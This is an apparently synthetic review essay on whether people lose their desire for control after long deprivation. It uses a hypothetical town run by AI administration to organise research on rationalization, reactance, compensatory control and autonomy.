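# Whether people stop wanting control after they lose it

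## What it means to stop wanting control

Control is the power to affect an outcome by one's own choices. A nursing-home resident who picks her own mealtimes has some control, as does a voter who can help remove a government. Desire for control is how much a person wants that power. Psychologists long assumed that people prefer, other things being equal, to control the events in their lives. Burger (1987) describes this assumption as widespread and links it to theorists such as Robert White, who described a basic motive to feel competent that people satisfy by acting effectively on their surroundings. Psychologists are less certain what happens to this desire when people lose control over something and do not regain it.

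People lose control when they move into institutions, lose their jobs, live through coups, or when software starts setting their shifts. Some go on wanting a say for the rest of their lives, and others seem not to miss it. This difference may matter more if governments hand much of their work to AI systems. In this report, "AI-run administration" means public administration in which AI systems make most decisions and the people they govern cannot readily take the power back. Nobody has lived under such an administration for decades, so evidence about how it would affect people's wish for control has to come from older kinds of loss.

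### A town with no complaints

Suppose AI has run a town's benefits, planning and licensing for thirty years. It decides who gets housing support, which home extensions people may build and which cafés may serve alcohol. Residents can file a complaint, but hardly anyone does. Three residents, Joan, Victor and Nadia, have never filed one.

Joan is content. Her payments arrive on time, the street looks fine, and she would turn down a seat on a planning committee. Victor wanted to open a repair workshop, but he stopped applying after the system rejected his first four applications. He would still like a say in what happens on his street, but he thinks nothing he does will make a difference. Nadia runs a café whose licence comes up for renewal every year. She suspects that the system counts complaints against the people who make them. She may be wrong, but she won't risk complaining to find out,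 and she ticks "very satisfied" on the annual survey.

Five things can come apart here:

- desire for control, or how much say a person wants;
- perceived control, a person's belief about how far their actions affect what happens to them;
- attempts to use control, such as complaining, appealing, voting or applying again;
- well-being without control;
- stated approval of whoever decides.

Only Joan has stopped wanting control, if indeed she ever wanted it.

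| | Joan: the desire has faded | Victor: he has given up | Nadia: she is afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for control | Lower than it was | Still there | Still there |
| Perceived control | Low, and it doesn't bother her | Low, and it does | Not so low: she thinks a complaint would have an effect, a bad one |
| Attempts | None, even if trying were easy and safe | None, because he expects to fail | None, because she expects a penalty |
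| Well-being | Back at its earlier level | Probably lower | Probably lower, worst at renewal time |
| Stated approval | The same in private as in public | A shrug | High in public only |

The town's records hold the complaints file and the survey. In the file the three residents are identical, and in the survey Nadia may well look happier than Joan. Silence is what one would see if the desire had faded, and it is also what one would see if people had despaired or if the administration frightened them, so by itself it is very weak evidence for any of the three. (Stating in public a preference one does not hold, because the true one is risky to state, has a name, preference falsification, and it does a great deal of damage to surveys taken under dictatorships.)

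The town has been without control over planning and benefits for thirty years, so a resident aged 28 has never had any. If she does not want it, this is not a desire that faded, because she never had the experience that might have made her want it. Interest in control can therefore fall in a town as people like her replace older residents, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Do the five really come apart?

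A good deal of data supports the distinction between wanting control and believing one has it. Jerry Burger, the American psychologist who did most to measure the desire, collects the correlations in *And the Wisdom to Know the Difference*, a chapter in a book on perceived control. The classic measure of the belief is Julian Rotter's locus of control scale, on which a high score means that a person attributes outcomes to outside forces. When Burger gave students that scale along with his own measure of the desire, the two correlated at −.19. Other researchers got −.11, .08 and −.29. The link is stronger with a different measure of the belief, with correlations between .32 and .48 in four of five samples, though the fifth shows −.20. Even a correlation of .48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Plenty of people want a lot of control and think they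 have little, as Victor does.

Those figures compare different people at one moment, so they show that someone like Victor can exist but don't track what happens to a person's desire in the years after they lose control.

The desire for control is also distinct from well-being. Across several published studies, people with a stronger desire for control report slightly less depression, although Burger found that they reacted worse in the laboratory to bursts of noise they could not stop. The mismatch hypothesis holds that people are harmed by the gap between the control they want and the control they think they have. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, and Burger's own six-month study of students did not support it. If it is right, people can close the gap either by getting more control or by wanting less.

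Joan likes what the system decides, but she might still mind that no person in town had a hand in the decisions. A procedural preference is a preference about how decisions are made and who makes them, apart from what is decided. Victor wants both a workshop and a say. If the system approved his workshop tomorrow, his complaint about outcomes would vanish, and whether he still had any complaint would depend on his procedural preferences. Most talk of people being "happy with" an administration doesn't separate their views of its decisions from their views of how it makes them, and neither do most surveys.

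### Asking people

Burger and Harris Cooper published the standard questionnaire, the Desirability of Control scale, in 1979. Respondents rate twenty statements, such as "I enjoy making my own decisions," from 1 (not at all true of me) to 7 (very true of me). The researcher adds up the ratings after reversing those for five statements where agreement indicates less desire for control, such as "Others usually know what is best for me." Totals range from 20 to 140. Burger and Cooper's original 453 psychology students averaged 100.5, or about 5 per statement, which is mild agreement. In *The Desirability of Control Scale*, McCutcheon (2000) found averages of 102 and 101 in two groups of adults around Orlando, Florida.

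The scale does measure something real. In McCutcheon's first study, before anyone filled in the scale, recruiters nominated acquaintances who fitted a written description of someone high or low in desire for control. The high group averaged 109.5 and the low group 90.5, a gap of well over one standard deviation. Scores are also related to behaviour. When Burger and two colleagues let participants choose who pricked their finger for a blood sample, people with high scores were more likely to do it themselves. But wanting control is only loosely connected to looking like someone who will seek it. When McCutcheon's second set of recruiters picked out acquaintances likely and unlikely to seek leadership, the difference in scores (104.3 against 98.7) was too small to rule out chance.

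The scale also suits the town poorly because it is mostly about personal life and work. A Hebrew edition, the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo's *The Desirability of Control Scale (DC)* (2024), prints all twenty statements, and only the second concerns government. In it, the respondent claims to enjoy political involvement because they want as much influence over government as possible. In McCutcheon's first study, that statement correlated at only .17 with the rest of the scale, and dropping it would have made the scale slightly more consistent. So a person could lose all interest in governing and their total score would barely change. *Measuring the Desire for Control*, a Spanish adaptation, splits the scale into four dimensions (foresight, autonomy, power and influence, and reactance, which is roughly resistance to other people's orders), and this is another reason to distrust a single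 score. Joan, for example, might have lost all interest in planning decisions and still insist on running her own kitchen.

Burger and Cooper built the scale to measure relatively stable differences between people, much as one measures extraversion. A person's score can still change, but to learn whether the desire for control fades, a researcher has to measure the same people before they lose control and long afterward. The similar averages in 1979 and 2000 have no bearing on this question, because they came from Americans who mostly had not gone through any particular loss of control.

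Reid, Haas and Hawkings had taken another route in 1977, with a questionnaire for elderly people on what they called the locus of desired control. They reasoned that control matters to people chiefly over things they value, and so they asked about everyday outcomes that old people care about and about whether the respondents felt able to bring them about. This suits a care home better than a general question about leadership does. It also brings wanting and believing close together, when the town's three residents need them kept apart. (Researchers who want the belief alone can use other instruments, such as the twelve-item scale by Lachman and Weaver that SPARQtools' *Sense of Control* describes.)

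Tying control to particular goals also risks mistaking a loss of interest in a goal for a loss of desire for control. In an eight-year study that Burger recounts, Brandtstädter and Rothermund asked adults how much control they had over goals such as good health, and how important each goal was to them. As people aged and lost control over some goals, those goals tended to become less important to them, and people who adjusted in this way were less depressed. Burger treats a goal's importance as a measure of desired control. That seems too quick, since Victor could stop wanting a workshop altogether and still object to having no say over the street. The study is decent evidence that people let go of things they can't get, but much weaker evidence that they stop wanting a say.

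### Watching people pay

People give up nothing when they say on a questionnaire that they want control, so economists prefer to observe what people will give up to keep it. But people also hold on to decisions because they expect to decide better, or at least more in their own favour, than someone else would. Economists have to rule out that reason to find out whether people value making the decision itself, regardless of the outcome.

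Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to do so in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In the first part of their experiment, one player held the right to make a decision that affected both their own earnings and a partner's. Whoever decided would choose between two projects and then choose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made the project more likely to pay. The player could keep the right or hand it to the partner, and had to state the minimum effort the partner must put in for the player to accept handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the right and delegating are equally attractive to the player, and each option is a gamble with known prizes and odds.

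In the second part, the same players saw those gambles again as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and stated how much sure money each was worth to them. Players who cared only about money should have valued the two equally, because they had treated them as equal before. The large majority instead put a higher value on the lottery that came from giving up the decision. On average, if the gamble that went with keeping the decision was worth 100 as a plain lottery, the one that went with handing it over had to be worth about 117 before a player would give up the decision, so deciding was worth about 17 for its own sake.

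This is the cleanest evidence that people care who decides and not just what they get. But the players in the laboratory still held the right when they priced it, and it concerned a decision they had met a few minutes earlier. People often ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to acquire it. Joan has had no say for thirty years, so she would be buying the right, not selling it. The price people put on a right they hold is a poor guide to what they would pay to recover one they lost long ago.

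### Offering it back

A stronger test would be to offer people control again, in exchange for a little of their time, and see who accepts. For example, the town could let any resident have their own planning and benefits cases decided by a panel of residents if they agreed to sit on it one evening a month.

The test should vary how much effort it takes to accept the offer. If it takes none, people may say yes out of politeness or curiosity, and if it takes a lot, the test mostly measures how busy they are. Victor has to believe that the panel really decides, so he should first see it overturn a few decisions. Otherwise his refusal would reflect his low opinion of his chances and reveal little about what he wants. Nadia has to be able to accept in secret, or at least keep her acceptance hidden from the licensing system. The panel should do about as well as the AI for the people who use it,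 since otherwise residents will be choosing between outcomes again.

The test also needs a comparison. Most people in ordinary democracies never stand for a planning committee, so if nine in ten residents of the AI-run town declined the offer, they might be no different from people elsewhere. A lower acceptance rate than in a similar town that had kept its council would be evidence that the desire for control had faded. Better evidence would be a rate that fell the longer people had gone without control. The finger-prick study is similar in that it offered people control if they accepted something slightly unpleasant, but its participants had not spent years without control beforehand, so it doesn't show whether the desire fades over that time.

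### Whether it fades, and whether that would matter

Suppose the town runs the test properly and Joan still says no. As far as anyone can tell, she has stopped wanting control, but that doesn't show whether the change is bad for her. Experiments and surveys can in principle settle whether the desire fades, but whether its fading would be harmless is an evaluative question that depends on what makes a life go well and on what governments owe the people they govern.

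Two of the four main views are about the facts. One is that people start to want things less when they can't have them, and may even think better of a restriction because they can't escape it. The other is that losing control makes people want it more, at least while they still see it as rightfully theirs.

The other two are about whether it matters that someone has stopped wanting control. Some psychologists hold that people need autonomy, meaning acting willingly and not under pressure, for their well-being whether or not they want it. The opposing view is that someone who has sincerely adapted and is living well has lost nothing important. Critics of that view reply that when people come to want less because they have fewer options, their preferences (called adaptive preferences) are poor evidence of how well they are doing.

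A view about whether people stop wanting control does not imply a view about the value of wanting or having it. Someone could think that Joan has really lost her desire for control and is worse off without it. They could also think that Victor will want a say until he dies, but that the town would not wrong him by refusing him one, as long as it approved his workshop in the end.

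## The view that people stop wanting what they cannot have

On this view, Joan is the normal case. It is unpleasant to want something that is out of reach, and since the town's residents can't change who runs planning, they change how much they mind. (The philosopher Jon Elster discusses this as "sour grapes," after Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes she can't reach are unripe.)

Psychologists have described several ways people might stop wanting control they have lost. They may rationalize a restriction, coming to think better of it because they are stuck with it. They may also adjust themselves to it until it bothers them less, or rely on someone more powerful to feel that things are under control.

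### Warming to what is coming

People seem to start rationalizing an event before it happens, even when they had no part in causing it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each survey opened with a forecast from supposed experts with an excellent record. Its five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's election would be for them.

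Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast favoured him, and they also liked Gore more when it favoured Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = .07). Independents and undecided voters showed no trend.

A forecast also tells people what other voters think, so the partisans may have just been adopting the majority's view. In a second experiment, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a small or very large tuition increase or cut. Students disliked a very large increase less when it was likely, and liked a very large cut less when it was unlikely. Small changes produced no such pattern. The effect was modest. The interaction between likelihood and size accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings that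 other factors leave unexplained (calculated from the published test statistic). Students still rated tuition cuts far above increases.

These students minded an outcome less when they expected it, but they may have cared just as much about who decided it. In the same paper, to check that large changes mattered more to students, the researchers asked a separate group of 183 students three questions, including how much say students should have in a change of that size, and averaged the answers into an index of involvement. The index was higher for large changes, but the likelihood of the change had no detectable effect on it. This is thin evidence, because only one of the three questions was about having a say, but it gives no sign that students wanted less say when the change looked harder to avoid.

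### Certain and avoidable restrictions

Other research finds that people value a freedom more when someone threatens it, an effect psychologists call reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people may either want a restricted freedom more or stop wanting it, depending on whether the restriction is certain.

In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (a standardized coefficient of 0.26, p = .04), and students told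 it was only probable viewed them less favourably (−0.18, p = .06). Among frequent drivers the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Infrequent drivers showed neither effect.

The second experiment comes closer to measuring desire. The researchers asked 258 US residents how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Some had first read about a planned ban, which was either certain or still subject to a vote. The material concerned the United States for half the participants and India for the other half. This comparison guards against a simpler explanation, that people infer a law is good because it is certain to pass, since they could infer the same about a law in India.

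The certainty of the ban mattered only when participants read about their own country. Compared with Americans who had read about no ban, those facing a definite ban valued phoning while driving less, and those facing a ban that might fail valued it more, even when the chance of failure was "quite small." The interaction between certainty and country accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation, using the same kind of calculation as before.

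This is the best evidence for the view that people stop wanting what they can't have, because participants came to value the freedom itself less. But the experiments had only about 25 or 30 people per group, and the participants read about a restriction for a few minutes instead of living under one. Laurin and colleagues also define an "absolute" restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but their experiments varied only certainty.

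In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when someone did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

The social psychologist Kristin Laurin then studied the question outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports her studies of responses to a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the presidency of Donald Trump. In all three cases, people rationalized the change more once it had taken effect than just before. The Trump study surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after the inauguration, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become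 more positive about him as more negative. Attitudes improved even among those who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of how he performed at the ceremony.

Trump had already won the election by the first survey, so people were not simply becoming more certain that he would be president. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin attributes the change to people looking harder for ways to feel better about something once it has happened. The two-to-one ratio shows the direction of the change but not its size, and someone who went from loathing Trump to disliking him would count as more positive.

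### Fitting oneself to the world

People can also cope with a loss by changing themselves. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) distinguish primary control (changing the world to fit one's wishes) from secondary control (changing oneself to fit the world). They expect people to turn to secondary control mostly after primary control has failed, though they concede that the evidence for this order is unclear and that people probably go back and forth between the two.

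They describe four forms, and the AI-run town could have all of them. In predictive control, people expect the worst to avoid disappointment, as Victor might by assuming that the system will reject anything he sends in. In illusory control, they ally themselves with luck, like a resident who thinks the system just happens to favour her. In vicarious control, they identify with a powerful person or group and share in its strength, as a resident might by taking pride in how well "our" system runs the town. In interpretive control, they find a meaning in events that makes them easier to accept. Joan might tell herself that no committee could weigh ten thousand housing claims fairly.

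Secondary control gives Joan no power over outcomes, because her payments would be the same whatever she told herself. Rothbaum and colleagues say the label is not crucial. They were criticising psychologists who took passive, withdrawn or submissive behaviour as a sign that people had given up on control. Rothbaum and colleagues think people rarely stop seeking control and usually just seek it another way.

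They support this with an experiment by the psychologist David Mettee in which people failed one test and then did well on a second. Mettee let them retake the second test, which gave them a chance to change their correct answers. Those who expected a later interview that would very likely confirm the earlier failure were more inclined to spoil their success than those who expected no further feedback. Those who knew for certain that the interview would confirm the failure let their success stand. Rothbaum and colleagues conclude that people will sacrifice a success to avoid a later disappointment, and people who had stopped caring how they did would not be disappointed. By the same reasoning, Victor's refusal to apply again could be a sign of how much he still wants the workshop.

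Interpretive control is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Joan may begin explaining why committees are worse as a way to feel in control, but if she comes to believe her explanation completely, she may no longer want a say.

The psychologists Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz deny that the underlying drive for control fades. *The primacy of primary control is a human universal* (1999) is their reply to Gould's criticism of their life-span theory of control. Shane and Heckhausen (2012) claim that the need for primary control stays high throughout life, while the capacity for it rises, peaks in midlife and then falls. The two views can be tested against each other, because if people wanted only what they could get, their desire for control should rise and fall with their capacity for it.

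According to the life-span theory, people who lose control change what they try to control. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2010) describe people giving up goals that have become futile or too demanding and replacing them with more suitable ones. Secondary control helps by keeping them motivated to pursue goals they can still reach. A resident who gave up on influencing planning decisions might put more effort into her garden, her children's schooling or running a choir.

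The argument for a constant drive is mainly evolutionary. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2019) reason that evolution would have shaped motivation to maximize people's effects on their surroundings, since food, shelter, mates and the welfare of offspring depend on those effects. That is a decent reason to expect people to keep wanting to affect something, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep wanting a say in town planning, which didn't exist for most of human history. The theory is also hard to refute with evidence about any single area of life, because its defenders can count a loss of interest there as a sensible change of goal. *Life-Span Theory of Control*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, allows that failure and loss of control may undermine people's motivation to pursue later goals unless they manage their reactions.

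So Heckhausen and Schulz could be right about people's general desire for control even if residents stop wanting control over their government. This is consistent with Brandtstädter and Rothermund's study, in which adults let go of goals they were losing control over. For the town, the desire that matters is the one for control over government.

### Leaning on God or the government

The theory of compensatory control assumes that people find randomness hard to bear. They would like to be in control themselves, but if they can't be, it helps to believe that God or a government is. *God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported three experiments in which a lowered sense of personal control led people to defend such outside systems more strongly. It also compared 67 nations and found that people with less sense of personal control supported governmental control more.

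If this is right, an AI-run administration could meet part of the need it had frustrated. The less residents could do for themselves, the more they would want the system to be competent and in charge, and some might then feel little need for a say.

The best-known experiment behind the theory was tiny, with nine people in each group. Participants recalled a recent pleasant event that they had controlled either completely or not at all, then rated how far they thought God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events. Those who recalled an event they hadn't controlled believed more strongly in a controlling God. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead, which suggested that people were looking for someone in charge and not just for comfort.

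In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They registered their methods and analysis in advance, and their team included Aaron Kay, the original paper's lead author. They found no effect on belief. On a seven-point scale, belief averaged 2.55 after the no-control memory and 2.76 after the control memory in the Netherlands, compared with 3.37 and 3.20 in the United States. The Dutch data were about 5 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and the American data about 11 times more likely.

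The replication casts more doubt on the method than on the theory. Participants recalled events they had little control over, but this didn't make them feel less in control of their lives. One American, for example, wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner. If recalling such events doesn't threaten people's sense of control, the experiment can't show how they respond when it is threatened. The replication also tested only belief in God, not the claim about governments, which is the one that matters for the town.

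Comparisons between people support the theory a little. Americans in the replication who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a rank correlation of −0.14), but the Dutch showed no such link. The causation in the American result could also run the other way, since someone who believes that God decides everything has a reason to feel less in control. Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country* describes an experiment with 79 people in Canada. Those who read that God could not intervene in human affairs supported their government more than those who read that God was constantly intervening.

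But none of these measures shows that people who rely on a government want less control for themselves. A frightened person can want both a strong government and a vote. Relying on others also doesn't seem to replace everything that personal control provides. *Beyond God and Government*, an analysis of data from 490,579 people in many countries, found that a sense of personal control predicted health, happiness and life satisfaction beyond what trust in government and reliance on God predicted.

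### When the wish should fade fastest

These mechanisms predict that people will stop wanting control fastest when the loss is certain, complete and orderly. The experiments on speed limits and phone bans support the prediction about certainty. The prediction about completeness has less support, but completeness is part of how Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction, and it makes sense because a partial loss leaves people something to fight for. The prediction about order comes from compensatory control, since a chaotic government is a poor substitute for personal control. For that reason, Kay and his co-authors expected Malaysian students to defend their government less in the uncertain weeks before the 2008 general election than afterwards, according to Scientific American's *In God We Trust*.

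The loss should also fade from people's minds faster if nobody points it out. But Laurin and colleagues warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, no matter how certain the restrictions are. They give the example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

The town meets these conditions about as well as any real place could. An awkward consequence of this view is that a weak appeals process might sustain the desire for control more than having no appeals process. If one appeal in fifty succeeded, residents would have a reason to keep caring about the ones that failed.

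### From days to decades

These studies measured attitudes within a single session or over a couple of months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* cites a longer-term example, the rise in American support for abortion rights in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. Attitudes shifted less after the ruling on same-sex marriage. But both rulings gave people freedoms, so they are weak evidence of how people get over losing one, and opinion may have moved for other reasons.

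A short-lived shift could still become a lasting one. A restriction that is certain at first usually stays certain, so the pressure to rationalize it continues. Meanwhile, people forget how the old arrangements worked, and fewer of their neighbours complain.

Rationalization may also stop before it takes anyone as far as Joan. It appeared among partisans but not independents, among frequent drivers but not infrequent ones, and over large tuition changes but not small ones. People apparently rationalize only what they care about. As a resident came to care less about planning, she would have less need to rationalize her exclusion from it, and the process should slow. It might take her from anger to resignation and no further. Habit, old age or the arrival of younger residents who had never had a say would have to account for the rest of the change. This is an inference from where the effect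 appeared, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to test it.

It also matters whether people would want control again if they could get it. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, suggested that citizens rationalize what a regime does while it seems permanent, and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. If so, people who still want a say can seem not to, because they don't expect to get one. Joan, by contrast, would turn down a seat on the planning committee if someone offered her one.

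An experiment could test whether certainty about a loss only suppresses the desire for what was lost or makes it fade. Researchers would tell people that a ban was certain, wait until they valued the lost freedom less, and then announce that the ban might be repealed. If people went back to valuing the freedom as much as those who had never faced a ban, the desire had only been suppressed. If they still valued it less, the desire had faded. Laurin and colleagues gave each participant only one version of the story, so their results can't show which happens. The desire would probably come back after ten minutes, but it might not after thirty years.

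## The view that losing control strengthens the wish for it

The opposing view is that people want control more once they have lost it. Its main source is the theory of reactance, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, when something threatens or eliminates people's freedom to behave in some way, they become motivated to restore it. Later researchers reached a similar view from the idea that autonomy is a psychological need, so people who lack it try to get it back.

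### What counts as a freedom

Brehm's theory is about particular behaviours, not liberty in general. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes a set of "free behaviors" that people believe they can engage in now or in the future. Nadia's might include putting tables on the pavement and staying open late on Fridays. Her free behaviours depend on what she believes she may do, not on what the law allows. She will resent an order to clear the pavement even if she was wrong to think she could use it, and she won't miss a legal right she has never heard of.

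Reactance is a motive to get something back, so it should be stronger when the freedom is more important and when the threat to it is larger. A ban on outdoor tables would hardly bother a café owner whose customers all sit inside. A threat also becomes larger if it seems to extend to other freedoms, according to *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, an early paper on the theory. So Nadia should resist harder if she takes the order about tables as a sign that the system will restrict her opening hours next.

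People can restore a freedom by doing the forbidden thing anyway. Even if they don't, reactance theory says they may want it more than before. But *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) points out that researchers have largely assumed that reactance is a motive. Attempts to measure it have mostly measured anger and the counterarguments people came up with, and someone can be briefly angry about a restriction without still wanting the freedom years later.

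The theory also allows that people may eventually stop wanting a lost freedom. Brehm later argued that people put most effort into goals that are difficult but possible, and little into goals that are very easy or impossible. Schumpe and Leander note that reactance should then be weakest when the forbidden behaviour has become impossible. This would explain why Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted restrictions that might still fail but rationalized those that were certain. So reactance theory and the sour-grapes view may agree about Joan, who cannot get control back.

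### People who never had the freedom

According to The Decision Lab's *Reactance Theory*, people can feel reactance only when they believe they have some freedom over the outcome. The town's 28-year-old resident never expected a say in planning, so she should feel no reactance at not having one. If reactance were the only reason people kept wanting control, the desire would disappear once the older residents died.

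She could still come to believe in the freedom without ever having had it. Her grandmother might tell her about the old council, or she might have friends in a town that kept its own. Brehm's definition also includes things people expect to be able to do later. If the administration promised to restore an elected council in ten years, she would expect that freedom and might react strongly if the administration then postponed it. Without such a promise, she would have less to resent.

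### Seeking autonomy when it is missing

Self-determination theory gives a reason to expect people to want control regardless of what they are used to. It treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, which Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) define as something essential for well-being. If people seek autonomy when they lack it, much as they seek food when hungry, the 28-year-old should want it too. Reactance theory gives a reason to expect this only if she believes the freedom is hers. Experiments have not settled the matter because researchers have restricted the autonomy of people who already had ordinary freedoms, not of people who grew up without them.

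Sheldon and Gunz (2009), in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements*, tested whether unmet needs make people want to meet them. They used a one-time survey, an experiment and a longitudinal study. People who felt short of autonomy reported a stronger desire for experiences that provide it. In the survey, causation could run the other way, since people who want a lot of autonomy are more likely to feel short of it. The experiment and the longitudinal study are less open to this objection.

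Other researchers looked for signs of the desire without asking people to report it. In *Restoration process of the need for autonomy* (2011), the French psychologist Rémi Radel and his co-authors reported three experiments in which they put participants in a controlling situation. Participants then recognized words related to autonomy more readily and showed a bias towards approaching them. They also conformed less in their judgments and relied more on their own standards. The paper describes this as a nonreactive form of autonomy, because participants judged for themselves rather than simply doing the opposite of what others wanted.

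### A key that gives orders

People who want autonomy back may not try to get it. In *Restoration processes after need thwarting*, Radel, Pelletier and Sarrazin (2012) proposed that people try only when they feel competent at what they are doing. They tested this with a computer version of Mahjong solitaire, in which players clear a board by matching pairs of tiles.

The first experiment involved 44 undergraduates at the University of Ottawa. Half had played the game more than ten times and half had never played. Before playing, they filled in a personality questionnaire that the experimenter described as unrelated to the study. A random half of the students then saw a false description of their personality for one minute. It described them as people who needed direction, disliked making decisions, and would end up in a well-structured job that required no initiative. The other half saw no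 description.

Everyone then played for six minutes. Players could press a key to see part of the solution, but it appeared as a command to remove certain tiles "NOW!", and they had to obey before continuing. The researchers treated use of the key as giving up autonomy. Two pilot studies gave some support for this. Students who generally acted more from their own interests and values used the key less (r = −.29), and students who used it less felt they had more choice during the game (r = −.37).

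On average, the description made no difference. Students who had read it pressed the key 2.63 times, compared with 2.45 for the others. But the description led experienced players to press the key less (p = .06) and novices to press it more (p < .05).

Experienced players might differ from novices in ways other than feeling competent, so the second experiment recruited 96 students who had never played and varied how competent they felt. After a minute of practice, the experimenter looked at each player's screen and either praised their skill or told them they didn't seem very skilled. The praised players used the key 3.48 times on average, and the criticized players 9.00 times. Praised players who had read the false description used the key less than those who hadn't (p < .05), while criticized players who had read it used the key more (p = .06).

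Players didn't need to feel especially skilled to resist. The praised players rated their competence at 3.83 out of 7, below the midpoint of the scale, while the criticized players rated theirs at 2.63.

After the game, the students had to tell real words from made-up ones. Those who had read the description recognized words such as "free" and "choice" faster than neutral words, by 81 milliseconds in the first experiment and 71 in the second. For the other students, the advantage was only 7 and 13 milliseconds. The advantage didn't depend on how competent the players were or felt, so the students who gave in to the key seemed to be thinking about autonomy as much as those who resisted it. Radel and colleagues suggest that people may give up on autonomy in one activity but save their efforts for the next, or make up for the loss elsewhere.

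This looks a lot like Victor, who still wants a say but has stopped applying. But the word task is a weak measure of wanting. The students had just read that they were the type who needs direction, and reading about a subject makes related words easier to recognize, whether or not the reader wants anything. The key also provided help, not just orders. Novices who believed the description, as most students did, may have used the key more because they thought they did better with direction. The groups were also small, with about 11 students each in the first experiment and 24 in the second, and two of the four key comparisons fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

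### Caring more about how others decide

People who lack autonomy may also pay more attention to how those in charge treat them. The psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen reasoned in *Procedural Justice as Autonomy Regulation* (2009) that they see a fair procedure as a sign that an authority means to respect their autonomy.

In his first experiment, 90 participants rated how much choice they felt they had in their lives. They later did a short task for which the experimenter would award them tickets in a €50 lottery. The experimenter asked some participants how many tickets they should get, and told others they would have no chance to give an opinion. Participants who were asked thought the experimenter treated them more fairly, and this effect was larger among those who felt they had little choice in life (a standardized coefficient of 0.56, against 0.30 for those who felt they had a lot).

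People with little choice in life may differ from others in many ways, so the second experiment took a choice away from some participants. Of the 108 participants, some chose between two tasks, some learned that there were two tasks but that the experimenter had picked one for them, and the rest heard of only one task. The experimenter then asked some participants for their opinion about the lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their task rated the fairness of their treatment about the same whether he asked (4.41 out of 7) or not (4.51). Those who had been refused a choice rated it 5.31 if he asked and 3.68 if he didn't.

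This supports the idea that losing control in one area makes people care more about procedure in another. It may be less encouraging for anyone who hopes people will demand control back. The participants who gave the highest fairness ratings were those the experimenter had refused a choice and then asked for an opinion, though they didn't yet know whether their opinion would affect how many tickets they got. Van Prooijen stresses that having a voice is different from having a choice, because authorities don't have to act on what people tell them. In the AI-run town, a comment box might please residents most when they have little control over anything else.

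### Resistance, then helplessness

Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people respond to losing control in two stages. Someone who expects to control an outcome and finds they can't first tries harder and gets angry. If they keep failing, they become convinced that nothing they do will work and stop trying.

As failures add up, a person's effort would rise above its normal level, then fall below it. If the outcome matters a lot, effort would peak higher and then fall further. People who were more confident at the start should resist for longer, because it takes more failures to convince them that they lack control. Someone who never expected control, like the 28-year-old, would show no initial rise in effort.

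*Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* reports a test of the model. Undergraduates attempted zero, one or four unsolvable problems and then did another task. After one unsolvable problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who tended to blame outside causes, and they did better on the next task. After four, the self-blamers felt more incompetent and did worse. This fits a rise followed by a fall, although mainly for people who blame themselves. Victor gave up after four rejections. Under the model, he should have fought hardest over the earlier ones, especially if he blamed his own applications.

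The sociologist Peggy Thoits describes a continuing debate over whether uncontrollable stress leads people to give up or to try harder, and calls the experimental findings inconsistent. A two-stage model, in which people try harder at first and give up after enough failure, can fit either result, because researchers can decide afterward whether the participants had failed enough to give up. To test the model properly, researchers have to predict when people will give up, or measure the same people before and after they do.

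Radel and his co-authors proposed a similar sequence for autonomy in 2011. They acknowledged that most earlier evidence showed people turning from autonomy towards other motives after losing it. To explain this, they suggested that people first try to restore autonomy and give it up only after a long deprivation. The three experiments in *Restoration process of the need for autonomy* tested only the first stage.

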